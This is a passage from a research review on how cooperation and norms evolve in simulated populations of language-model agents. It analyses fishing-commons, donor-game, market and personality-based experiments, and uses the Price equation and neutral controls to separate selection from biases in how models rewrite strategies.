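The agents followed their assigned strategies in every decision, both when ordering and when punishing. This is a useful check that the model can follow instructions, but it also means the model contributed little to the evolution. It carried out strategies that Boyd and Richerson had defined, and a formula determined how those strategies spread. No agent could invent a new strategy or permanently refuse to cooperate, since even reluctant cooperators start cooperating after being punished. Dissanayake and colleagues describe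 the study as preliminary and call for longer runs with more agents.

In *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*, Boyd and Richerson describe moralists, who punish anyone who breaks a rule or fails to enforce it. This punishment can stabilise a harmful rule as well as a helpful one, so it does not by itself explain why a population would settle on a rule that benefits its members.

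### Fishing under a shared rule

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, presented in May 2026, let agents propose and vote on the rule themselves. Ten villagers fish from a lake that holds at most 300 fish. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and its catch is proportional to this effort and to the number of fish in the lake. If R fish remain after everyone has fished, the stock then grows by

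r × R × (1 − R/300).

The fish stock grows fastest when the lake is half full. At that level, the villagers can take a total of 45 fish per round without shrinking the stock in a rich environment (r = 0.6), but only 15 in a harsh one (r = 0.2). Every villager also has to eat a fixed amount each round and dies if its savings fall below zero. A run ends when the fish run out or the first villager dies, so fishing too little can also end a run.

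The agents do not know these formulas. In each round they make four kinds of decision:

- They choose how much effort to put into fishing.
- They see other villagers' efforts and total payoffs, and may name one villager to punish for violating their personal strategy or the community's policy.
- They revise their personal strategy and propose a policy for the community.
- They vote on the proposals. All agents receive the exact wording of the winning policy in the next round.

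A punished villager loses 10 units, more than twice its share of the best sustainable catch in the rich environment and almost seven times its share in the harsh one. Punishing a poor villager could therefore kill it and end the run. The prompt mentions a cost to the punisher, but Gupta and colleagues set it to 0 in their parameter list. If the language-model runs used that value, punishment was not costly in the sense used here, and agents saved nothing by leaving it to others.

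Gupta and colleagues' experiment has no generations, since the same agents remain until the run ends and adapt by reading about one another's results. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, a strategy can spread because its owner survives and newcomers read it, even if no existing agent changes its own. Dissanayake and colleagues' agents also stay alive, but a formula copies successful strategies word for word from one agent to another. Gupta and colleagues used a similar formula only for the simpler, rule-based agents they simulated for comparison. Their language-model agents could ignore the highest earner, and the vote favoured policies that appealed to most agents, whether or not their supporters had earned the most. Better results in their experiment are therefore evidence of learning and collective choice, not of inheritance under selection.

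Gupta and colleagues compared seven models, with ten runs of up to 50 rounds for each condition. The agents started with selfish instructions (such as to catch as much as possible), altruistic ones (such as to preserve the lake for future generations), or a mixture of the two. In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 populations survived significantly longer than all others and often reached the 50-round limit, especially after a selfish start. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o populations typically lasted about 30 rounds. The choice of model accounted for 28 per cent of the variation in survival time, and the starting instructions for 2 per cent.

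Differences between models were smaller in the harsh environment, where they accounted for 6 per cent of the variation. Only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B differed significantly from each other. Altruistic starts helped Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o in this environment, while the smaller models collapsed early whatever their instructions. In the rich environment, smaller models often did better after a selfish start, because altruistic villagers sometimes caught too little and starved.

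In examples of the adopted policies, populations on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both began by recommending maximum effort. By round 10, the DeepSeek-R1 policy had cut effort to 0.6, while the GPT-4o policy still allowed 0.9. The GPT-4o limit fell to 0.6 only by round 30, about when its populations typically collapsed. These examples suggest that GPT-4o changed its targets too slowly, whereas Gupta and colleagues write that it kept them essentially unchanged. The DeepSeek-R1 villagers later called for contributions to a common pool, although the game did not allow any.

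To find out what kept the populations alive, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about other villagers' results, or both. They ran these tests with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B.

| Version | Average survival in rounds |
|---|---|
| Neither | 16.2 |
| Others' results only | 17.6 |
| Vote only | 27.1 |
| Both | about 23 |

They did not report the last value, but it follows from their overall average of 21.0 if all four versions count equally, as the sample sizes imply. Voting alone lengthened survival by about 11 rounds, while seeing others' results alone added little more than one. Showing others' results to agents that could vote appears to have shortened survival by about four rounds. With selfish starting instructions, populations that could vote but not see others' results lasted 38.2 rounds on average. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents in selfish populations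 copy the current top earner, which is often an agent that is overfishing.

The benefit of voting depended on the model. GPT-4o populations with only the vote survived 16.7 rounds on average, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. A shared rule helps only if agents propose a suitable one in time and then follow it.

Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment in round 15 for the rule-based agents, and the fish then ran out faster. They never switched it off for the language-model agents, so the experiment cannot show whether these agents followed the adopted policy to avoid punishment or only because it was in their prompt.

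### Is refusing a bad recipient justified?

Members of a group have to agree on who deserves punishment, whether they enforce a rule by fines or by withholding help. Enforcement by withholding help also depends heavily on whether observers accept a refusal to help when it is justified.

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models as observers. Each prompt describes a donor and a recipient, and states whether the model previously considered the recipient good or bad and whether the donor helped. The model must then call the donor "good" or "bad". Combining different names, phrasings and situations produced 43,200 prompts, a quarter of them for each combination of recipient's reputation and donor's action. The shares of "good" answers in the four quarters together describe the model's norm.

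All models except Llama 2 7B largely agreed that helping a good recipient is good and refusing to help one is bad. They disagreed about bad recipients. The table shows how often some of the models called the donor good.

| Model | After refusing a good recipient | After helping a bad recipient | After refusing a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.2% | 26.5% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.5% | 62.0% | 69.9% |
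| GPT-4o | 19.7% | 99.7% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 83.8% | 68.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 14.5% | 99.6% | 62.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.4% | 95.6% | 13.5% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 0.0% | 100.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.0% | 46.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 84.9% | 100.0% | 83.5% |

Ten of the 21 models called the donor good in more than half of the cases where the donor refused a bad recipient. One of them, Llama 2 7B, was just as lenient towards donors who refused good recipients, so its answers do not show that it treated refusal as justified punishment. The other nine distinguished between the two, but usually not consistently. In most model families, newer and larger versions were more likely to accept refusal of a bad recipient as justified. One exception was Gemma 2, whose 9-billion-parameter version accepted it in 49.7 per cent of cases, while the 27-billion-parameter version almost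 never did.

When the prompt described a concrete need, such as money for food, and spelled out the costs and benefits, models were almost 40 per cent less likely to accept a donor's refusal to help a bad recipient than when the request was vague. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to give a verdict, particularly on donors who had refused to help, and its percentages exclude those cases. The prompts call the recipient bad without explaining why, so they do not directly test whether a model would excuse someone for refusing to help a known free-rider.

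### From judgements to cooperation

Pires and colleagues then asked what would happen if people relied on these judgements. They simulated a population of 100 in which everyone adopts the language model's opinion of each donor. Each member follows a simple strategy: always help, never help, or help only those with a good reputation. Members copy more successful strategies according to the Fermi rule and occasionally switch at random. The language model acts only as a judge.

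How often donors helped in the long run differed widely between four textbook norms when b = 5, c = 1 and everyone agreed on reputations. All four norms approve of helping good recipients and disapprove of refusing to help them.

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient is | Refusing a bad recipient is | Share of encounters with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | bad | good | 96% |
| Simple standing | good | good | 75% |
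| Image scoring | good | bad | 51% |
| Shunning | bad | bad | 24% |

Cooperation thus rises when observers accept justified refusals, whether or not they approve of helping bad recipients. Most of the models had norms between image scoring and simple standing. Only Llama 3.3 70B, the model that Dissanayake and colleagues used for their diners, came close to stern judging. GPT-4o's norm resembled simple standing but led to little cooperation, because it also excused a fifth of refusals to help good recipients, which weakened the incentive to help them.

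The ranking reverses when people form their opinions separately and do not share them. Suppose A considers B bad and refuses to help, while C considers B good. Under stern judging, A believes the refusal was justified, but C considers A bad. People who disagree about A then disagree about how to treat A, which leads to further disagreements. Cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero in this condition. Norms close to image scoring, such as that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, still supported moderate cooperation, because observers who look only at the donor's action rarely disagree.

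Vallinder and Hughes's donor game resembles the second condition, because each donor interprets a trace independently and agents never exchange opinions. A norm that excuses justified refusal might therefore be less useful there than the theory of public reputation suggests.

Prompting can change a model's norm, though not always towards the one that is best in theory. When Pires and colleagues told four models that the goal was to maximise cooperation, all four became less willing to excuse a refusal to help a recipient with a bad reputation. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate of excusing such refusals fell from 69.9 to 44.3 per cent. This moved the models towards image scoring, which is the better choice if opinions are private but not if reputations are public.

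GPT-4o is the only base model in both this study and the donor-game experiment. In this study, it usually judged that refusing to help a bad recipient was justified, yet cooperation declined in all five of its donor-game populations. Unlike a model that only judges other people's decisions, an agent in the donor game has to work out from a few percentages who deserves help, and has to give up its own resources to provide it.

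## Selection, biased rewriting or chance

Giving could have risen in the Claude populations without selection. Newcomers in the donor game receive a prompt to modify the survivors' advice. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet tends to make that advice more generous, donations will rise from one generation to the next even if generous agents survive no more often than stingy ones. Chance could also play a part, because luck strongly influences which strategies survive in a population of twelve agents.

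Vallinder and Hughes concede they cannot rule out a mutation bias. In the best run of each model, new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less.

Vallinder and Hughes also looked for selection in these runs by comparing the donations of agents that survived a generation with those of agents that did not. Selection favoured generous agents in six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run. They see this as a sign that the Claude population rewarded generosity, but they call the effect quite weak. Ten generations have only nine transitions between them, and if survival had nothing to do with generosity, the more generous agents would still survive in six or more of the nine about one time in four. If the two models did not differ, a gap this wide in Claude's favour would arise about 8 per cent of the time.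 Each run was also the highest-scoring of five with its model, and a run in which generous agents happened to survive is more likely to score highly.

### The Price equation

A count of generations ignores how much more generous the survivors were, and it can't be compared with the effect of rewriting. An equation that George Price published in 1970 puts both on the same scale. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, the change in the average value of a trait between parents and offspring is

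change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is a parent's trait value, such as the share of its resources that it donates. Its fitness, w, is its contribution to the next generation relative to the average, so the average of w is 1. Δz is the offspring's trait value minus the parent's, and E is the average over all parents.

The offspring's average trait value is E(w × (z + Δz)), because a parent with twice the average fitness counts twice. Subtracting the parents' average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w × Δz). Since the average of w is 1, the first two terms equal the covariance of w and z, which is positive when parents with high trait values also have high fitness.

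The covariance is the selection term. The other term, transmission, covers every systematic difference between parents and offspring. Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, which follows from the definitions and holds for any population. It divides a change that has already happened into the part due to selection and the rest, but it cannot predict what a population will do next.

In genetics the transmission term is usually close to zero, because cells copy DNA faithfully and mutations occur regardless of whether they are useful. A steady trend is therefore evidence of selection. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that this inference fails for culture, because people forget, simplify and improve what they learn.

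He simulated 1,000 singers per generation for 20 generations. Each new singer learned from five members of the previous generation, and the trait passed on was how unpredictable the songs were. In one population, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, who copied the songs accurately on average. In another, learners chose their teachers at random but simplified what they heard. In a third, singers with complex songs attracted more learners, but the learners lost so much of the complexity that songs became simpler anyway. The three declines in complexity looked almost identical, although selection caused the first, played no part in the second and opposed the third.

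### Splitting a change in donations

To apply the equation to the donor game, let each survivor have a fitness of 2, one unit for keeping its own place and one for its share of influence on the six newcomers, who all read the same six strategies. The six agents that drop out have a fitness of 0. The selection term then equals the survivors' average donation minus the average of the whole old population. The full equation becomes

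change in mean donation = (S − M) + ½(N − S) + ½(S′ − S),

where M is the old population's mean donation, S is what the survivors gave in the old generation, S′ is what they give in the new one, and N is what the newcomers give.

Suppose an old population gave 50 per cent on average. Its survivors gave 52 per cent and still do, and the newcomers, who make up half of the new population, give 56 per cent. The new mean is therefore 54 per cent. Of the four-point rise, two points come from selection (52 − 50) and two from rewriting (half of the four-point gap between newcomers and survivors).

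A small bias in rewriting would be enough to explain Claude's best run. Without selection, newcomers would have to give 8.7 per cent more than the survivors to produce the run's rise of 4.35 per cent per generation, for example 54.4 per cent of their resources when the survivors gave 50. Half of the agents are new in each generation, so a strategy in the tenth has been rewritten about four and a half times on average, and small changes can add up.

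Even with every donation recorded, the three terms do not correspond exactly to three causes. The survivors keep their written strategies, but many of these strategies call for larger donations when the trace shows generous ones. If the survivors in the example went from 52 to 54 per cent for this reason, the new mean would be 55. The equation would then assign two points to selection, two to the newcomers and one to the survivors. But the newcomers saw the same generous traces, and they might also have given 54 per cent if they had used the survivors' strategies. In that case, rewriting would have contributed only one point, half of the gap between 54 and 56, and the more generous surroundings would have contributed two.

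Newcomers also read the survivors' final scores. Suppose the survivors gave 52 per cent on average but the richest of them gave 56, and every newcomer copied the richest. The newcomers would then give four percentage points more than the average survivor without any bias towards generosity. If the equation weighted all six survivors equally, this increase would be counted as transmission, although the newcomers were in effect selecting strategies by payoff.

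Luck affects the selection term. If the donations of twelve agents have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, removing six agents at random typically shifts the mean by about 3 points up or down, more than the two points of selection in the example. If the agents keep differing this much, these shifts would typically add up to about 9 points over nine transitions. The scores of the three successful Claude runs imply rises of roughly 20 points or more, so luck in survival is unlikely to explain all three unless the agents differed far more than this. It could easily account for a modest trend such as Gemini's.

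Other results from the donor game give conflicting clues about whether a bias was at work. Changing the donation multiplier did not reverse any model's trend. This is consistent with a bias that does not depend on payoffs, but selection might also have favored the same trend in all three versions. The shorter trace, however, slowed the growth of cooperation with Claude, and a bias that operated regardless of circumstances would not depend on the trace. But the strategy prompt describes the trace to newcomers, so changing the trace could also change how they rewrite advice.

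### An arithmetic market with random replacement

Experimenters usually measure a mutation bias with a neutral condition, a control run in which they replace agents at random. Inheritance and rewriting continue, but success no longer affects which agents survive or have offspring. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included this control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* because the donor-game experiment lacked it.

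Each of their populations had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each of 25 rounds, all agents received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), with new numbers every round. The agents differed only in their system prompts. The same model created each new agent by rewriting an existing agent's prompt, with an instruction to vary it freely. The 20 founders' prompts were rewritten versions of a single plain prompt.

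Every agent in the two market conditions started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for each answer it submitted. In the accuracy condition, each wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right more than 80 per cent of the time to make a profit. In the token condition, there was no fine for wrong answers, but each token (a word or part of a word) of output cost one unit, so an agent had to answer in fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit. Agents whose balance fell below zero left the population, and a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable survivors replaced each of them.

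In the neutral condition, money did not affect which agents were removed or copied. Each round, Pilgrim and colleagues removed two random agents and replaced each with a rewritten copy of another random agent. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens per answer, round 1 | Tokens per answer, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
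| Tokens cost money | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents in this experiment could not plan for selection, because they had no memory and their prompts did not mention payments or bankruptcy. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about either topic. By contrast, new agents in the donor game know the rules and the survivors' scores, and the experimenters ask them to reason about what would succeed. Part of any shift in their strategies could therefore be deliberate design, which Pilgrim and colleagues excluded.

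Accuracy collapsed in the token condition even though wrong answers were not penalized there. Agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens and accuracy was 0.82. It was almost as strong under random replacement, so it comes from the model rather than from selection. Prompts evolved in the token market included "You are a silent calculator", while those in the accuracy market included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations.

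Selection in the donor game is similarly indirect because it acts on final resources. It changes donations only to the extent that generous agents finish richer or poorer than others. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) used the Price equation to track such side effects in reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly rewarded answers more likely. They gave a small model arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded it only for correct answers. When at least half of the suggestions during training were right, the model later followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. The equation's selection term closely matched the measured change.

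### How much of the change was bias?

In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market and by 29 points in the neutral condition, where replacement was random. Without the neutral condition, they might have credited selection with the whole rise in the accuracy market. The accuracy market finished 27 points above the neutral condition, and the token market finished 57 points below it.

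The rise in accuracy in the neutral runs was not statistically significant after correction. The uncorrected p-value was 0.039, meaning that a result at least this extreme would occur 3.9 per cent of the time if accuracy had no tendency to change. Pilgrim and colleagues ran twelve tests, which makes a false positive more likely, and correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.117. They accept that some mutation bias may exist. The test statistic implies that accuracy rose in at least seven of the ten neutral runs, whereas random drift should raise it in some runs and lower it in others. More neutral runs would probably have shown whether the rise came from mutation bias or chance.

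The neutral condition's rise in accuracy can't simply be subtracted from the accuracy market's, because the two conditions had different amounts of rewriting. An average of 0.74 agents per round went bankrupt in the accuracy market, while two per round were removed at random in the neutral condition. By round 25, a typical prompt had been rewritten about 2.4 times since the founders in the neutral condition, but less than once in the accuracy market. The neutral condition's rise is therefore probably larger than the rise rewriting alone would have produced in that market. The token market can be compared more directly with the neutral condition, because its turnover was almost the same, at 1.99 agents per round.

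Pilgrim and colleagues attribute three of the four changes in the two markets to selection. The fourth, the increase in tokens in the accuracy market, did not differ significantly from the increase under random replacement. Claude's rewritten prompts may simply tend to produce longer answers. A similar tendency could explain why donor-game strategies became more complex with all three models, whether or not cooperation grew.

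Pilgrim and colleagues also traced every final agent back to one of the 20 founders.

| Condition | Founders with descendants in round 25 | Share of agents descended from the leading founder |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 5.1 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 1.3 | 93% |
| Random replacement | 6.7 | 32% |

Under random replacement, two thirds of the founders lost all their descendants by chance, so the disappearance of most early strategies is not evidence of selection. In the token market, which had about the same turnover, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs. This never happened under random replacement. The family trees are therefore evidence of selection that does not depend on measuring accuracy or tokens, and researchers could draw the same kind of tree for strategies in a game.

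Donor-game researchers could also add a neutral condition, but the market results do not settle what happened in the donor game. The arithmetic task involves no cooperation, because an agent's answer cannot help or harm the others and its accuracy does not depend on their prompts. The market experiment also used a newer Claude model, and a model that tends to write more careful instructions for arithmetic may not tend to write more generous strategies.

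### Chains of rewriting without selection

Transmission chains provide more general evidence about the effects of rewriting. In these chains, one agent rewrites a text, the next rewrites the result, and so on. No text competes with another, so any consistent trend must come from the rewriting itself.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran 50-step chains with six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o Mini. They started from 20 human-written texts and told the agents to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They ran each combination of model, text and instruction five times, for a total of 1,800 chains, and measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the texts were at every step.

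For each combination of model, task and property, they fitted a straight line to predict a text's final value from its initial one:

final value = I + s × initial value.

If s lies between −1 and 1, applying the line repeatedly leads to the same point, I/(1 − s), wherever the text started. They call this point an attractor and define its strength as 1 − s. For example, suppose I = 0.4 and s = 0.5 for positivity, which they measured on a scale from −1 to 1. A neutral text (0) would reach 0.4 after one chain, 0.6 after two and 0.7 after three, approaching 0.8. A text that started at 1 would fall towards 0.8.

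They found an attractor in every combination. Attraction was strongest for toxicity, which soon fell to almost nothing. It was also stronger when the instructions left more freedom, so continuing a text produced the strongest attraction and rephrasing it the weakest. The donor game's instruction to modify advice into one's own strategy leaves considerable freedom, so strong attraction would be plausible there too, although the chains in this study carried ordinary texts rather than game strategies.

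If strategies have attractors too, a mutation bias may not always push in the same direction. A model with an attractor at 75 per cent giving would raise the generosity of a strategy that gives 50 per cent and lower that of a strategy that gives 95 per cent. Claude and GPT-4o might have attractors at different levels of generosity, which could move their populations in opposite directions without any selection.

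A single rewrite can be a poor predictor of a chain's final text. In one of the tasks, texts by Mistral 7B were less toxic than those by Llama 3 8B after the first step, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic. Change can also come in bursts. In a chain of 50 agents in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), stories passed through several agents unchanged, then changed, then stayed the same again. In an experiment of only ten generations, one such burst could look like a trend or a sudden response to selection.

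Newer models also return to familiar forms. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models make 300 successive changes to a small computer program that controlled an agent on a grid, and accepted every valid change. They counted both different programs and different structures. Programs that differed only in details such as left or right counted as the same structure.

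The main experiment tested 50 wordings of the instruction with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The median chain visited only about ten structures. Conventional random mutation visited about 143 from the same starting programs, so the language allowed many more. The number varied greatly with the wording, averaging 1.7 structures per chain when the instruction was to apply "a small mutation" and 140 when it asked for "exploratory modifications".

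The models differed just as widely. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. Gurkan and colleagues ran each model only once per instruction, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

Such convergence can be mistaken for selection, and it can also weaken selection. Gardner explains that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. If a model rewrites all strategies into nearly the same form, little variance remains for selection to act on, even if a better strategy would earn much more.

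Selection may slow convergence. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) tracked features such as word order and the variety of constructions through ten generations of generated language. The difference between five separate runs fell by more than half. When the researchers filtered the output for quality, the language still converged, but more slowly.

### A neutral run of the donor game

A neutral version of the donor game would keep the twelve agents, the twelve rounds and all the prompts, but choose the six survivors at random. The prompts should still say, falsely, that the best half survive, because reading about competition may itself change how generous agents are. Changing both the wording and the selection rule would make their effects impossible to separate.

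Even if survivors were chosen at random, newcomers who saw their true scores could still favour the highest earner's strategy. Shuffling the scores among the survivors would control for this without changing the prompt's format. Testing random survival and shuffled scores separately, together and not at all gives four conditions.

| Survivors | True scores shown | Scores shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Six richest agents | the original experiment | selection through survival, but not through newcomers' choice of whom to copy |
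| Six random agents | selection only through newcomers' choice of whom to copy | rewriting and chance alone |

If donations among Claude agents rose as fast in the last condition as in the original experiment, rewriting would be enough to explain the growth of cooperation. If donations stayed level in that condition but rose in the others, payoffs would have to contribute. The same test is needed for GPT-4o, because the decline in its agents' donations could come from a bias against generosity, the success of free-riders or both.

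Vallinder and Hughes propose a different test, comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. Researchers could show the same set of traces to agents using each survivor's and newcomer's strategy and record their donations. Any difference would come from the written strategies, not from how generous the surrounding agents were. Researchers could also ask the model to rewrite strategies with many different levels of generosity, and use the straight-line method of Perez and colleagues to locate an attractor.

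As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a neutral run of the donor game. Five runs per condition would be too few. Three of the original five Claude populations became cooperative, and even if none of five neutral populations did, a difference that large in the same direction would occur 1 time in 12 if selection had no effect. Twenty runs in each of the four conditions would have cost about $820 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the price Vallinder and Hughes paid in 2024.

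## Populations that inherit a character

In Vallinder and Hughes's experiment, newcomers inherit advice about how much to give. Other researchers pass on a description of an agent's character, from which the base model infers how such an agent would behave. Selection acts on the behaviour, but the next generation inherits the description. The model can therefore affect the outcome through any mutation bias it has when rewriting descriptions, and through how it translates a word such as "selfish" into behaviour in the game.

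### Personality descriptions as genes

Suzuki and Arita (2024), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, bred populations of 30 agents, each with a personality description of about ten words. Each pair of agents played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, so agents could repay each other directly and did not need reputations. In every round, both agents earned 4 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned 0. These payoffs match a donor game in which both players decide at once whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 4, with 1 added to every payoff.

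The base model was a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Suzuki and Arita asked it what an agent with a given description would do after each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. They stored the answers as a fixed strategy, so the model did not make a new decision in every round. In the prompt, they called the options "Strategy A" and "Strategy B" and instructed the model to act out the personality. They also instructed every agent, whatever its personality, to maximise its own money regardless of the other agent's.

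In each generation, every agent played all the others, and each action had a 5 per cent chance of flipping to its opposite. Agents then left offspring in proportion to their average payoff. For 5 per cent of the offspring, Llama 2 rewrote the inherited description, using a mutation prompt with instructions to rephrase part of the text within ten words and shift the tone towards cooperative or selfish, with the direction chosen at random. In one example, it changed "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals" to "Collaborative spirit with a dash of self-motivation".

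Suzuki and Arita ran 15 trials of 1,000 generations. They describe one in detail, in which cooperation rose and collapsed.

| Generation | Share of cooperative actions |
|---|---|
| up to about 300 | 5% |
| about 350 | 55% |
| about 450 | 40% |
| about 850 | 75% |
| about 900 | 15% |

The initial cooperation rate of 5 per cent is exactly what accidental flips would produce if every agent always intended to defect. The dominant description in this phase was about pursuing personal gain and neglecting the group, and its strategy cooperated after only one of the 16 histories. During the most cooperative phase, the dominant description began "Thrives in teamwork", and its strategy cooperated after ten of them. Then the description "Prioritizes personal success and growth at all costs" spread, and cooperation collapsed.

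Suzuki and Arita say this last personality almost always defects, but the strategy they print for it cooperates after six of the 16 histories. That strategy is also identical to the one they print for "Values collaboration for personal gain and growth". Unless one of the two is a misprint, Llama 2 derived the same behaviour from descriptions with very different tones.

### What the words decided

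To check how Llama 2 interpreted the personality descriptions, Suzuki and Arita generated 50 strategies from each of the seven initial descriptions. The most selfish description led to cooperation in about 10 per cent of answers and the most cooperative in about 70 per cent. Mixed descriptions gave less consistent answers. In the evolutionary trials, the model derived each description's strategy only once, so chance variation in the answers could determine whether a mixed personality spread.

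Cooperation averaged 31 per cent over all trials. In a control experiment without a language model, agents inherited the 16 responses directly and mutation flipped one or two of them. Cooperation in the control averaged 50 per cent. Suzuki and Arita conclude that populations with personality descriptions got stuck in defection more often.

The gap may not be due to selection. Random flips make cooperation and defection equally likely, so the control would average 50 per cent cooperation even if payoffs had no effect. The equivalent figure for the personality version is unknown. It could easily be lower, because even the most cooperative starting description produced many defections and every agent was instructed to maximise its own money. It could be measured with a neutral condition in which parents are chosen at random.

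Such a condition would also show whether selection caused the rises and collapses. With a 5 per cent chance of rewriting at each birth, a line of descent passes through about 50 rewrites in 1,000 generations. Random drift over that many rewrites could move a population from selfish descriptions to cooperative ones and back.

Populations that started from the same seven descriptions moved in both directions, so the words alone did not determine the outcome. Friendly words also did not guarantee friendly behaviour. "Caring" and "genuinely" were among the words with the highest average payoffs. They appeared in a description that combined personal growth and recognition with concern for others' feelings, and agents with this description did well partly by defecting against cooperators.

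These word rankings are fragile. Suzuki and Arita counted only words that at least 500 agents had carried, but a single description can pass that threshold by filling a population of 30 for 17 generations. Their 2023 preprint of the same title, which reported ten trials with the same model, applied no such threshold, and its highest-earning word was "thrill-seeker". Agents that carried it exploited a cooperating partner in 71 per cent of rounds.

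A newer model might derive different strategies from the same descriptions. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave personality profiles to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and set one trait at a time to an extreme. According to PsyPost's *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, a profile's effect depended on both its traits and the model's capacity for strategic reasoning.

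### Boldness, vengefulness and metanorms

In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's 1986 norms game, a player's character consists of two inherited numbers. Boldness is the player's readiness to cheat despite the risk of punishment, and vengefulness is its readiness to punish cheats. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) adapted the game for seven GPT-4 agents and wrote each agent's levels into its prompt in the form "5 out of 7".

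Each agent first either takes a test honestly for about 50 points or cheats for about 30 more. All agents learn who cheated and discuss the scores in turn. A speaker can either name the next speaker or spend 20 points to take 90 from anyone in the group. This is costly punishment, as in one version of the donor game. An agent gains from cheating only if it expects to be punished less than once for every three times it cheats.

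Second-order free riders, who let cheats off, never lose the 20 points that punishing takes, so selection can make agents less vengeful until cheating is safe again. Axelrod's remedy was a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish. Under the metanorm, an agent that saves 20 points by letting a cheat off risks losing 90. Punishing the cheat loses fewer points on average if the chance of being punished for not doing so exceeds 20/90, or about 22 per cent.

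Horiguchi and colleagues first ran groups with high or low levels of each trait, ten times each, without selection. Agents punished most when both traits were high, although some of these groups never punished. In two of the ten discussions among bold and vengeful agents, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat retaliated. In two more, almost everyone cheated, and the agents punished those who had punished cheating.

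Horiguchi and colleagues call this behaviour a type of metanorm and conclude that metanorms can arise through conversation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this conclusion. But in the discussions Horiguchi and colleagues describe, cheats punished the punishers, which protects cheating. Axelrod's metanorm suppresses cheating by punishing agents who fail to punish cheats, and no agent in these discussions did that. Punishing the punishers is the kind of harmful rule that Boyd and Richerson warned punishment could stabilise.

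Conformity among agents is also weak evidence of a norm. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that researchers have to make agents' expectations observable and isolate what shapes them. In this game, they could ask each agent before the discussion whether it expected others to punish it for staying silent.

### What evolved in the norms game

Horiguchi and colleagues then added selection for 40 generations. The two highest-scoring agents left two copies each, the middle three left one each, and the bottom two left none. One randomly chosen agent also received a new random value for boldness or vengefulness.

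The agents differed widely in both traits at first but grew more alike, and the average for each trait fluctuated around the middle of the scale. Punishment increased at first and then stabilized. Horiguchi and colleagues conclude that a balance between the two traits is crucial to an agent's survival.

The same pattern could arise without selection. In a population of seven, repeated copying quickly makes agents alike, whatever their scores. New random values also pull the average towards the middle of the scale. Over 40 generations, a line of descent has about a 95 per cent chance of receiving at least one new value for any given trait, so most of the influence of its starting level is lost. Horiguchi and colleagues show one such run and no comparison run without selection.

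In a third experiment, Horiguchi and colleagues replaced the numbers with personality descriptions of about ten words, which GPT-4 wrote and later rephrased. They ran five trials of 40 generations. Cheating remained common in one trial, but the cheats soon died out in two others. Trials with more cheating generally had more punishment. The researchers attribute the differences partly to the initial pool of personalities, although similar pools also led to different strategies. With only five trials and no fixed scale for comparing the descriptions, nobody can tell how much of the outcome came from selection and how much from GPT-4's rephrasing.

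### Four moral dispositions

*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), also known as *Why Are We Moral?*, simulates a hunter-gatherer society in which agents compete for survival. Each run started with eight agents, two of each moral type. Most runs used GPT-5 Mini.

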